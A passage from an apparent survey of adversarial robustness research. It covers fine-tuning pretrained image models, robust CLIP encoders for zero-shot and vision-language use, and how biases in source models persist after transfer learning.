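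All six methods worked much better when they started from a robust ImageNet model, and full fine-tuning lost its lead. Adversarial linear probing had the highest robust accuracy of the six on Caltech-256. To explain the change, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on clean images and counted whatever robustness remained as inherited from pretraining. By this measure, 99% of a fully fine-tuned Swin transformer's robustness on Caltech-256 came from adversarial training on the new task, compared with 13% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning had lost almost all of the robustness from pretraining and then relearned it from a much smaller dataset.

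Their remedy, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), is meant to keep both sources of robustness. It is the head-first method of Kumar and colleagues, but it starts from a robust model and uses adversarial training in both stages. The second stage can be full fine-tuning or a parameter-efficient method. Any layers that such a method adds start at zero, so they initially have no effect. The results for full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer were as follows.

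| Target task | Clean, random head | Clean, RoLI | Robust, random head | Robust, RoLI | Robust, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 94.18% | 59.12% | 60.85% | 37.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36% | 76.25% | 35.62% | 37.38% | 25.46% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35% | 83.78% | 49.13% | 55.42% | 54.47% |
| CUB-200 | 70.83% | 74.28% | 31.55% | 32.03% | 24.56% |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85% | 91.55% | 24.79% | 45.57% | 45.45% |

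Across the five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points on average. Under AutoAttack, the average gain in robust accuracy was 3.53 points.

RoLI's effect varied widely between tasks. With full fine-tuning, it raised robust accuracy by 20.78 points on Stanford Dogs but by less than two points on three of the other four tasks. On Stanford Dogs, training the head alone reached the same clean accuracy as both stages together, and nearly the same robust accuracy. The Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, so the robust features already suited them, and RoLI mostly kept fine-tuning from damaging those features. On CUB-200, RoLI lowered the robust accuracy of all three parameter-efficient methods that Hua and colleagues combined it with, by between 1.5 and 4.2 points.

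Two training runs on clean images, one with linear probing and one with full fine-tuning, give a fair indication in advance of how well frozen robust features will suit a task, and they take little compute. Across 51 models, the performance of linear probing relative to full fine-tuning in ordinary training correlated at 0.896 with its relative performance in adversarial training.

### Raising epsilon on a schedule

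Most people don't have a robust pretrained model to start from, because nearly all the popular ones are standard. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) asked why adversarial full fine-tuning of standard models works so poorly. They used six standard models and five datasets, none of them large, and trained for 50 epochs.

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. When fine-tuning included attacks at ε = 4/255 from the start, clean accuracy took about 10 epochs to exceed 5% on Caltech-256, 25 on Stanford Cars, and more than 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 aircraft variants. The longer this delay, the lower the final clean accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. Even attacks at ε = 1/255 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14 points.

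A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that early in training, a model gives the correct aircraft a probability of 0.7 on a clean image, but an attack reduces this to 0.0001. The clean loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.4 and the adversarial loss is −ln 0.0001 ≈ 9.2. A model that ignores the image and gives all 100 aircraft the same probability has a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 in both cases. Adversarial training minimizes only the adversarial loss, which is lower for the second model even though it can't tell aircraft apart. This fits what Ngnawé and colleagues saw on Stanford Cars, where the clean loss stayed almost equal to the adversarial loss for about 20 epochs and neither fell much.

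They therefore let the model learn the task first and raise ε gradually. At epoch t, the limit is

ε(t) = α(t) · ε_target

where α(t) is 0 before epoch T₁, rises as (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) between T₁ and T₂, and is 1 from T₂ onwards. With T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 and a target of 4/255, training goes like this:

- Before epoch 12, the model trains on clean images.
- From epoch 12, ε rises by 0.16/255 per epoch. It is 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and 3.2/255 at epoch 32.
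- From epoch 37 to the end, ε stays at 4/255.

They took both numbers from the worst case in their earlier tests, a Swin transformer on FGVC-Aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11, and adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed ε had begun to adapt by roughly epoch 37. The next table gives the standard Swin transformer's clean and robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, under a ten-step version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

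| Target task | Fixed ε | Scheduled ε |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
| Stanford Cars | 60.20% / 29.70% | 84.70% / 43.20% |
| CUB-200 | 72.25% / 41.87% | 82.29% / 41.61% |
| Caltech-256 | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.89% / 26.89% | 72.70% / 24.32% |

The schedule makes training succeed on the tasks where a fixed ε fails. On other tasks it mainly raises clean accuracy, sometimes slightly reducing robustness. The fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations of model and dataset at 4/255, but in only two at 8/255.

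Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge models by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target limit, ε. The schedule improved expected robustness in every case, including on Stanford Dogs, where it rose from 44.17% to 48.50% even though accuracy at ε itself fell. The measure makes sense if many inputs will be clean or only slightly altered. It is less suitable for a system that faces a determined attacker, who would have no reason to use a perturbation smaller than ε.

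The gradual rise in ε matters as well as the delay. When ε jumped from zero to its target, accuracy usually collapsed to its starting level and did not recover. Raising ε steadily from the first epoch to the last worked nearly as well as the full schedule.

The schedule weakens the claim by Liu and colleagues that robust pretraining is "indispensable", but the starting model still matters. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust models, so we can compare three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image). Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at ε = 4/255.

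| Target task | Standard ImageNet start, scheduled ε | CLIP start, scheduled ε | Robust ImageNet start, fixed ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 78.4% / 38.0% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 89.4% / 61.5% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 88.9% / 57.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

With the schedule, the standard ImageNet model matches or exceeds the robust one in clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 6 to 24 points lower. On Stanford Cars, though, the CLIP model beats the robust model on both measures. The same CLIP model had 2.8% clean accuracy on that task with a fixed ε, so testing it only that way would have made it look like a poor choice.

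### Forty pretrained models compared

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, whose linear probing results favoured adversarial pretraining, is the broadest test of starting models. It covers 40 pretrained models on six datasets, with two training losses and three fine-tuning protocols, for 1,440 configurations. It measures each configuration's accuracy on clean images, on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur or snow, and under AutoAttack with three ways of limiting the perturbation, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

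One loss is ordinary adversarial training at ε = 4/255. The other is TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. TRADES did better overall, especially with large models. It still trains the model directly to classify clean images correctly, which may help avoid the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues found.

A standard ConvNeXt ranked first after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. It had been pretrained with labels on ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. Its accuracies over the 30 combinations of dataset and test condition add up to 19.79, an average of 66%. The best adversarially pretrained model, also a ConvNeXt, ranked ninth with a total of 16.63. Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets.

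These two models also differ in their pretraining data. The robust one was pretrained only on the smaller ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images. Five architectures in the benchmark give a fairer comparison, because their standard and robust versions were both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The scores are again sums out of 30.

| Architecture | Standard start, adversarial training | Robust start, adversarial training | Standard start, TRADES | Robust start, TRADES |
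|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 14.39 | 13.77 | 16.42 | 16.63 |
| ConvNeXt, medium | 14.19 | 10.63 | 15.60 | 14.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.89 | 11.79 | 8.87 | 9.83 |
| DeiT, medium (transformer) | 8.40 | 11.17 | 6.86 | 13.21 |
| ViT, large (transformer) | 11.31 | 7.74 | 12.50 | 9.28 |

Starting from an adversarially pretrained model gives better results in five of the ten comparisons and worse results in the other five. It helps the ResNet-50 and DeiT considerably and hurts the ViT about as much, for no obvious reason. Differences in the original training recipes may matter more than whether the pretraining was adversarial. For the large ConvNeXt, using more pretraining data made a bigger difference, raising the TRADES score from 16.42 to 19.79.

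With only five epochs of full fine-tuning, robust models took the first four places in the ranking by Borda count. The batch size was 1,042, so all 1,020 training images in the flower dataset fitted into one batch, and five epochs meant only five weight updates. The highest total score was 7.73, so even the best configuration had an average accuracy of about 26%. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned for five epochs, but on 50,000 images, and also found that adversarial pretraining made a large difference.

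Much of the dispute over robust pretraining therefore comes from differences in how much fine-tuning can change the model. If most weights stay frozen or training is very short, the robustness has to come from the starting model. This agrees with tests by Shafahi and colleagues, in which frozen robust features beat adversarial fine-tuning when there were very few images per class. Long fine-tuning of all the weights can build robustness in a standard model, particularly one pretrained on a lot of data.

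The studies also measure different things. Hua and colleagues compared starting models using only transformers, at ε = 8/255, where adapting a standard model is harder. The benchmark uses 4/255 for training, and two of its five test conditions involve no attack, so a model can rank highly partly because of good clean accuracy. This may be why robust pretraining has no consistent advantage in the benchmark's matched pairs but does beat standard ImageNet pretraining in the ConvNeXt results of Ngnawé and colleagues, which report accuracy at the full ε separately. A developer who cares mainly about worst-case attacks still has good reason to prefer a robust model if one exists for the chosen architecture.

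### Certified robustness and the role of clean accuracy

All these robust accuracies were measured by running attacks. Certified robustness instead guarantees that no attack within ε can succeed, and for large images it usually relies on randomised smoothing. This method resembles the feature smoothing of Xia and colleagues, but it takes a majority vote of the predictions on noisy copies of the image instead of averaging their features. If the winning class has a probability p above one half under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in Euclidean length can change the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that length is about 0.64.

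The classifier has to work on noisy images, so developers fine-tune it with noise instead of attacks. One drawback, according to *Certifying Adapters* (2024), is that each noise level needs its own training. More noise usually allows a larger safe distance, but less noise often gives better certified accuracy at short distances. Training with noise also typically lowers accuracy on clean images. Certification is slow too. The method in *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* speeds it up by 70–80% by reusing verification results from pretraining and updating only some of the weights, with a slight loss of certified accuracy.

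In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) examined certified robustness and robustness to actual attacks on 12 downstream tasks with different amounts of data. They concluded that pretraining helps because it raises standard accuracy, not because robustness transfers to the new task. Suppose 60% of a model's correct predictions survive an attack, with or without pretraining. If pretraining raises standard accuracy from 50% to 80%, robust accuracy rises from 30% to 48%.

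This explanation is plausible when data are scarce, since that is when pretraining improves clean accuracy most, but it can't explain every gain. Hendrycks and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points while clean accuracy fell slightly. The standard and robust ConvNeXt models of Ngnawé and colleagues had almost identical clean accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft, but their robust accuracy was 38% and 62%, respectively.

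## Robust encoders reused without retraining

The methods described so far all train at least a new head for each downstream task, but some pretrained models can perform a new task without any change to their weights. If a provider made such a model robust once, its users would not need to do adversarial training themselves. Most research on this possibility uses CLIP, an image and text model that OpenAI released in 2021.

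### How CLIP classifies without training

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and all embeddings have the same length so that images and text can be compared. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images from the web. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions.

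To classify an image, a user does the following.

1. Put the name of each class into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" and run the phrases through the text encoder.
2. Run the image through the image encoder.
3. Choose the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples from the new task. In the formula f(x) = W g(x), g is the image encoder, with its output scaled to length 1, and the rows of W are the text embeddings, so the user creates the head W by naming the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. It did poorly on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images.

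### Two ways to make the image encoder robust

Ordinary CLIP has practically no resistance to adversarial attacks. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) proposed a remedy called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). Since users' tasks aren't known in advance, TeCoA trains on a labelled proxy dataset, usually ImageNet. The text encoder stays frozen and supplies one embedding for each ImageNet class. At each step, PGD changes the images so that CLIP misclassifies them, and training then moves the attacked images' embeddings towards the text embeddings of their correct classes. Zero-shot robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

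*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) pointed out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. The only text it uses is the names of ImageNet classes, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training can change the length arbitrarily, which harms models that use CLIP's embeddings without rescaling them.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. For each image it minimises

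max ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where g₀ is the original encoder and g is the new one. The feature penalty that Shafahi and colleagues used on CIFAR was similar, but it compared features only on clean images and its reference model was already robust. Here the reference model is fragile, and the new encoder has to give an attacked image the features that the original gave the clean one.

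This loss serves both purposes. Suppose that, for a given image, the distance in the loss is at most D under every allowed perturbation. Zero perturbation is allowed, so the clean features are within D of the originals. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new features by at most 2D, which limits the image's contribution to the adversarial sensitivity score.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖ / ‖g₀(x)‖. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. Zero-shot classification therefore survives if the features stay close to the originals, and any social biases in those features presumably survive too.

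Both kinds of encoder were trained for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% as much computation as pretraining CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets under the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Encoder | ε in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
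| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Much of the robustness carries over to tasks not used in the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 19 points, and FARE reduces it by about 7 points less than TeCoA at the same training limit. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA does much better than FARE under attack (44.3% versus FARE's 33.3% at 4/255, when trained at that limit), as expected, since it uses ImageNet's labels.

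FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from a single dataset, PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. The FARE encoder scores about 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, so FARE's real advantage is in clean accuracy.

Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With FARE trained at 4/255, robust accuracy at that limit is 74.4% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, but 2.6% on aircraft variants. Clean accuracy on satellite images falls from 62.6% to 18.3%.

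### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are language models that answer questions about images, and both get their visual input from a frozen CLIP encoder. FARE roughly preserves CLIP's original embeddings, so Schlarmann and colleagues could swap in the robust encoder without changing anything else.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy from 74.5% to 68.3% and raised its accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0.0% to 30.5%. With TeCoA, accuracy was 63.2% on clean images and 31.7% under attack. Both encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the picture. On a test of this error, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

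They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack worked in all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP, but never with either encoder trained at 4/255. This comes close to the "choke point" that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for, where one provider's fix protects many applications. But causing some wrong answer is much easier than forcing an exact sentence, and attacks still often succeed at it on VQAv2.

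### Keeping CLIP's original training objective

Fine-tuning CLIP to sort images into ImageNet's classes is quite different from its original training, which used captions. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead continue the original contrastive training on one million captioned web images. Their method, AdvFLYP, perturbs all the images in a batch together to make them match their captions poorly, then updates the image encoder to restore the matches. A fuller version adds penalties for shifts in the attacked images' features and in their predicted matches to the captions.

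They compared it with earlier methods on a smaller CLIP model, training each method with a two-step attack at ε = 1/255. The results are averages over 14 datasets, with attacks at the same ε.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
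| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty for predictions that depart from the original CLIP's. TGA-ZSR adds a loss based on which parts of the image match the text. TGA-ZSR looks like the best of the earlier methods under PGD, but AutoAttack breaks it completely, so its PGD result is probably due to gradient masking. Xing and colleagues also report an average over three attacks, which gives TGA-ZSR 25.41%, but this overstates its robustness because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

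AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy even without the penalties. The change of objective explains only some of this improvement. When Xing and colleagues generated captions for ImageNet's images and trained on those with the contrastive loss, robustness improved over earlier methods, but by less than with web images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also uses richer text to guide adversarial fine-tuning. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) adapts the limit on feature drift to each image.

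FARE is much less robust here than in its own paper, where it was about as robust as TeCoA. It also loses much less clean accuracy, only 2.6 points. With such small perturbations in training, keeping the features close to the originals seems to do too little to make them stable. The robustness in this comparison holds only against tiny perturbations. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 2.49% for TeCoA and 3.98% for the full version of AdvFLYP.

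### Attacks on the text

A robust image encoder does not protect against changes to the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE's loss to the text encoder, so that a sentence with one altered character keeps the embedding of the original.

PGD does not work on characters, which cannot change by small amounts. The LEAF training method instead uses an attack that tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where the loss is highest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack also rejects changes that create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning. Without this rule, training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%.

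Adding the robust text encoder to a FARE image encoder raised accuracy under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.2% when sorting news articles by topic. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, and robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 47.6% to 46.0%. A small loss is unsurprising because the text encoder supplies the classifier's head. Using the robust text encoder without FARE left accuracy under image attacks at 0.0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter image and text together.

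### Natural variation

Small pixel changes are only one way for an image to mislead a model. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on images that contain no such perturbations:

- photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat labelled "dog"
- ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers get wrong
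- generated pictures of odd scenes, from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day"

Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests, which covered classification, marking out objects in images, and answering questions. It averaged 34.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading words, both lower than ordinary CLIP's averages. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder without adversarial fine-tuning, was the most reliable overall.

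The audit averages over families of models, so differences in size or architecture may account for some of the gap. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every method from the same CLIP model. PMG-AFT raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.75% to 61.74% but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 29.71% to 12.32%. AdvFLYP with penalties reached only 13.32% on ImageNet-A, so training on varied web images did not prevent the loss. A developer who tested only on ordinary ImageNet images could miss it.

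### Learning a task from examples in the input

Transformers can also adapt through in-context learning, where the input contains a few labelled examples followed by a new case to classify. The examples define the task, and the model's weights stay the same. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that robustness from pretraining can carry over to new tasks of this kind, even if all the examples are clean.

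In the proof, every task has two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and its inputs have the form

x = y · U a

where a is a list of d features drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. U is a random rotation that differs from task to task, so the model has to work out from the examples which directions matter. The attacker may then move the new case by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

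For independent features, the best classifier on clean data gives feature i the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's mean and λᵢ is its variance. The best classifier under attack uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attack size ε. For example, if one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, the clean weights are 1 and 10. With these weights, both features add equally to the score on average, but changing the second feature moves the score ten times as far as changing the first by the same amount. An attacker therefore gains most by changing the second feature. At ε ≈ 0.35, τ is 0.5 and the robust weights are 0.67 and 0.20. The classifier with the clean weights is wrong 8% of the time on clean inputs and 85% under attack, while the one with the robust weights is wrong 15% and 25% of the time.

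Kumano shows that a transformer can compute the second kind of classifier from the examples if it has at least as many layers as there are different variances among the useful features. The average of y · x over the examples estimates the direction of the mean. Further layers multiply this average by the examples' covariance, and combining the products gives the right weights.

Adversarial pretraining finds such a solution. With T pretraining tasks and N examples per task, the error under attack exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve by at most a constant times

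1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap however large T and N become, because it learns the first kind of classifier. The exception is when all the useful features have the same variance. Both formulas then give weights in the same proportions, so standard pretraining is just as good.

The assumptions are restrictive. The features are Gaussian, with the same means and covariance in every task, so a new task is only a rotated version of the old ones. The attack must be too small to cancel the mean. The transformer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax step of real transformers, and the main theorem assumes that pretraining finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training finds these weights covers only a two-layer model in which most weights are fixed. Robust prediction also needs a number of examples proportional to √d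 to come as close to its best error as standard prediction comes to its own with one example.

Experiments with six-layer transformers and ordinary softmax attention suggest that the effect also occurs beyond the simplified model. On two-class tasks made from Caltech-256 classes absent from pretraining, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by ten points.

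These are still small models, and the attacker can change only the case to be classified. Earlier work that Kumano cites found that an attacker who can also alter the examples can make a transformer give any output. Nobody knows whether adversarial pretraining would be useful at the scale of today's large models, and Kumano leaves that test to organisations with enough computing power.

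## Biases of pretrained image models after fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning often destroys a pretrained model's robustness, but it may leave some of its biases intact. Training on a new task mainly changes how the model responds to things that vary in the new data, so a bias that involves anything else may remain.

### Why an absent cue keeps its influence

Salman and colleagues make this argument with a linear classifier, which has a list of weights w and no hidden layers. Its predicted probability for an input x is σ(w · x), where the logistic function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier has a bias if some feature of the input, such as a patch of colour, changes the score a lot. Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which for one training example is

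(σ(w · x) − y) x

The label y is 0 or 1, so the part in brackets is a single number and each update is a multiple of a training input. The total change in w is a sum of these multiples, so it lies in the span of the training inputs. The weights therefore cannot change in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than values in each input.

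Suppose a source model has a weight of 0.5 on the object's shape and 3 on the amount of yellow in the corner of the picture. No target picture has a yellow corner, so their yellow value is always 0.

1. The picture (2, 0) has the label 1. Its score is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.
2. The gradient is (0.73 − 1) × (2, 0) = (−0.54, 0).
3. Subtracting it changes the weights to (1.04, 3).
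4. Later updates leave the yellow weight alone too. Say that training ends at (2, 3).

The finished model gives the picture (−1, 0) a probability of 12%. Adding a yellow patch in the corner changes the picture to (−1, 1) and raises the probability to 73%. Testing the model on more target pictures would not reveal the problem, because none of them has a yellow corner.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a theorem that describes the final weights exactly. If the loss has a minimum and training runs until it converges, then

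final weights = w\* + (the part of the source weights perpendicular to the target data)

where w\* depends only on the target data. So the source model's yellow weight survives only if the target pictures never vary in yellow. If yellow corners appear equally often in both classes and say nothing else about the label, training brings the weight to about zero. If they appear mostly in one class, training gives them a large weight, even if the source model ignored them.

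In a deeper network, fine-tuning can change the weight on a cue that is absent from the target data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* covers a network with a linear feature extractor B and a linear head v, whose score is v · Bx. The gradient for B again consists of multiples of the training inputs, so B's response to an absent cue stays the same, but the head can scale that response up or down. Suppose B produces a single feature with a weight of 1 on shape and 3 on yellow, the absent cue, and the target task needs a total weight of 2 on shape. Linear probing changes only v, so it has to set v to 2, which puts a total weight of 6 on yellow. Full fine-tuning in very small steps, starting from v = 0.5, increases both v and the shape weight in B. It ends near v = 1.3 and B = (1.55, 3), with a total weight of about 3.9 on yellow. In this example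 the bias survives both methods but is weaker after full fine-tuning than after linear probing.

Real networks also have nonlinear layers, where the same weights respond to many different patterns, so an absent cue may not keep exactly the same influence. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much bias a real image model retains.

### Four biases followed into new tasks

Salman and colleagues first planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, which has 118 dog classes, and leaving the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and another on the original, then adapted both to a range of new tasks whose training data contained no squares. To measure the bias, they added the square to test pictures that the adapted model had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong. The square might cause a few errors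 by covering part of the picture, so the comparison with the model trained on the original dataset is essential.

With frozen features, the square caused more errors on every new task if the source model had seen it on dogs. Full fine-tuning weakened this effect but did not remove it. The bias transferred even when only a small fraction of the source pictures had the square. Adding the square to more pictures made the source model more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the adapted model more sensitive. When the researchers adapted other architectures to CIFAR-10, the bias again transferred with frozen features, but after full fine-tuning all of them were less sensitive to the square than the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 results may therefore overstate how much of the bias usually survives full fine-tuning.

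The researchers then added squares to random target training pictures, equally often in every class. Full fine-tuning on these pictures removed the bias, as the theorem for linear classifiers would suggest. Training only a new head on frozen features could not remove it completely.

Their next experiment used people as the cue. From MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, they chose source pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They trained a model on these, then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. Afterwards, a person in the picture still pushed the model strongly towards "dog", both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. This fits the linear argument well, since pictures without people provide no training signal to change how the model responds to people.

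The third bias was toward using gender to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The biased source data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The unbiased source data had 2,500 faces from each of these four groups. The target data came in three versions, each with 5,000 old and 5,000 young faces. One had only women, one had 80% women, and one had equal numbers of men and women in both age groups. In every version, the model from the biased source relied more on gender than the model from the unbiased source, whether fine-tuning changed only the head or the whole network.

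Finally, the researchers looked for biases that ImageNet models have without any tampering. Overlaying a chain-link pattern on ImageNet pictures makes such a model more likely to predict "chainlink fence", a yellow circle makes "tennis ball" more likely, and a hat makes "cowboy hat" more likely. CIFAR-10 has none of these classes, but adding the patterns to its test pictures still shifted the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet heavily towards certain classes, with either method of adaptation. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch kept a nearly even spread of predictions. The fence pattern had similar effects on models for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

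| Bias of the source model | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | Balanced target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | Survived | Survived, but weaker | Partly survived with frozen features, disappeared with full fine-tuning |
| People as a cue for dogs | Survived | Survived | No test |
| Gender as a cue for age | Survived | Survived | Survived with both methods |
| ImageNet's fences, tennis balls and hats | Survived | Survived | No test |

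The ImageNet result is the most realistic of the four but has the weakest control, since a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 differs from an ImageNet model in far more than its exposure to fences. The planted biases allow a cleaner comparison because the two source models differ only in the data that created the bias. But the MS-COCO and CelebA experiments used the same task before and after transfer. Fine-tuning needs to change little in a model that can already tell old faces from young ones, so the bias was probably more likely to persist in these two tests.

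### When enough new data overwrite the bias

Wang and Russakovsky reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later. They always updated all the layers, and their target data included both men and women. Their most biased source model was a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA only to recognise gender. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes and measured the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

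The model from the gender-trained source was more biased than all three others on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). This is a fairly low rate of transfer for a source model that had learned only gender, though some projects have fewer than 1,024 images.

To see what set the four attributes apart, Wang and Russakovsky measured each attribute's correlation with gender and its salience, or how easy it is to learn compared with gender. They measured correlation as the share of women among the people who have the attribute (in a set with equal numbers of men and women, 50% means no correlation). To measure salience, they trained a network on images in which gender and the attribute always coincided, then separated the two in the test images to see which one the network had learned. Eyeglasses are very salient, while a slightly open mouth is not.

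Bias transferred more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and when it was less salient than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but the analysis had only 22 data points, two for each attribute, and the confidence intervals are wide. A plausible explanation is that an inherited gender feature helps a model most when gender predicts the label well and the visual evidence for the attribute itself is hard to see.

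As Wang and Russakovsky increased the number of fine-tuning images from 16 to the full 130,000, the models from the gender-trained source and from a less biased one became equally biased. This happened at about 512 images for earrings, which are easy to see and less strongly tied to gender, and at about 4,096 for eyebags. A network trained from scratch was fairer on small datasets but much less accurate, so avoiding pretraining was a poor solution.

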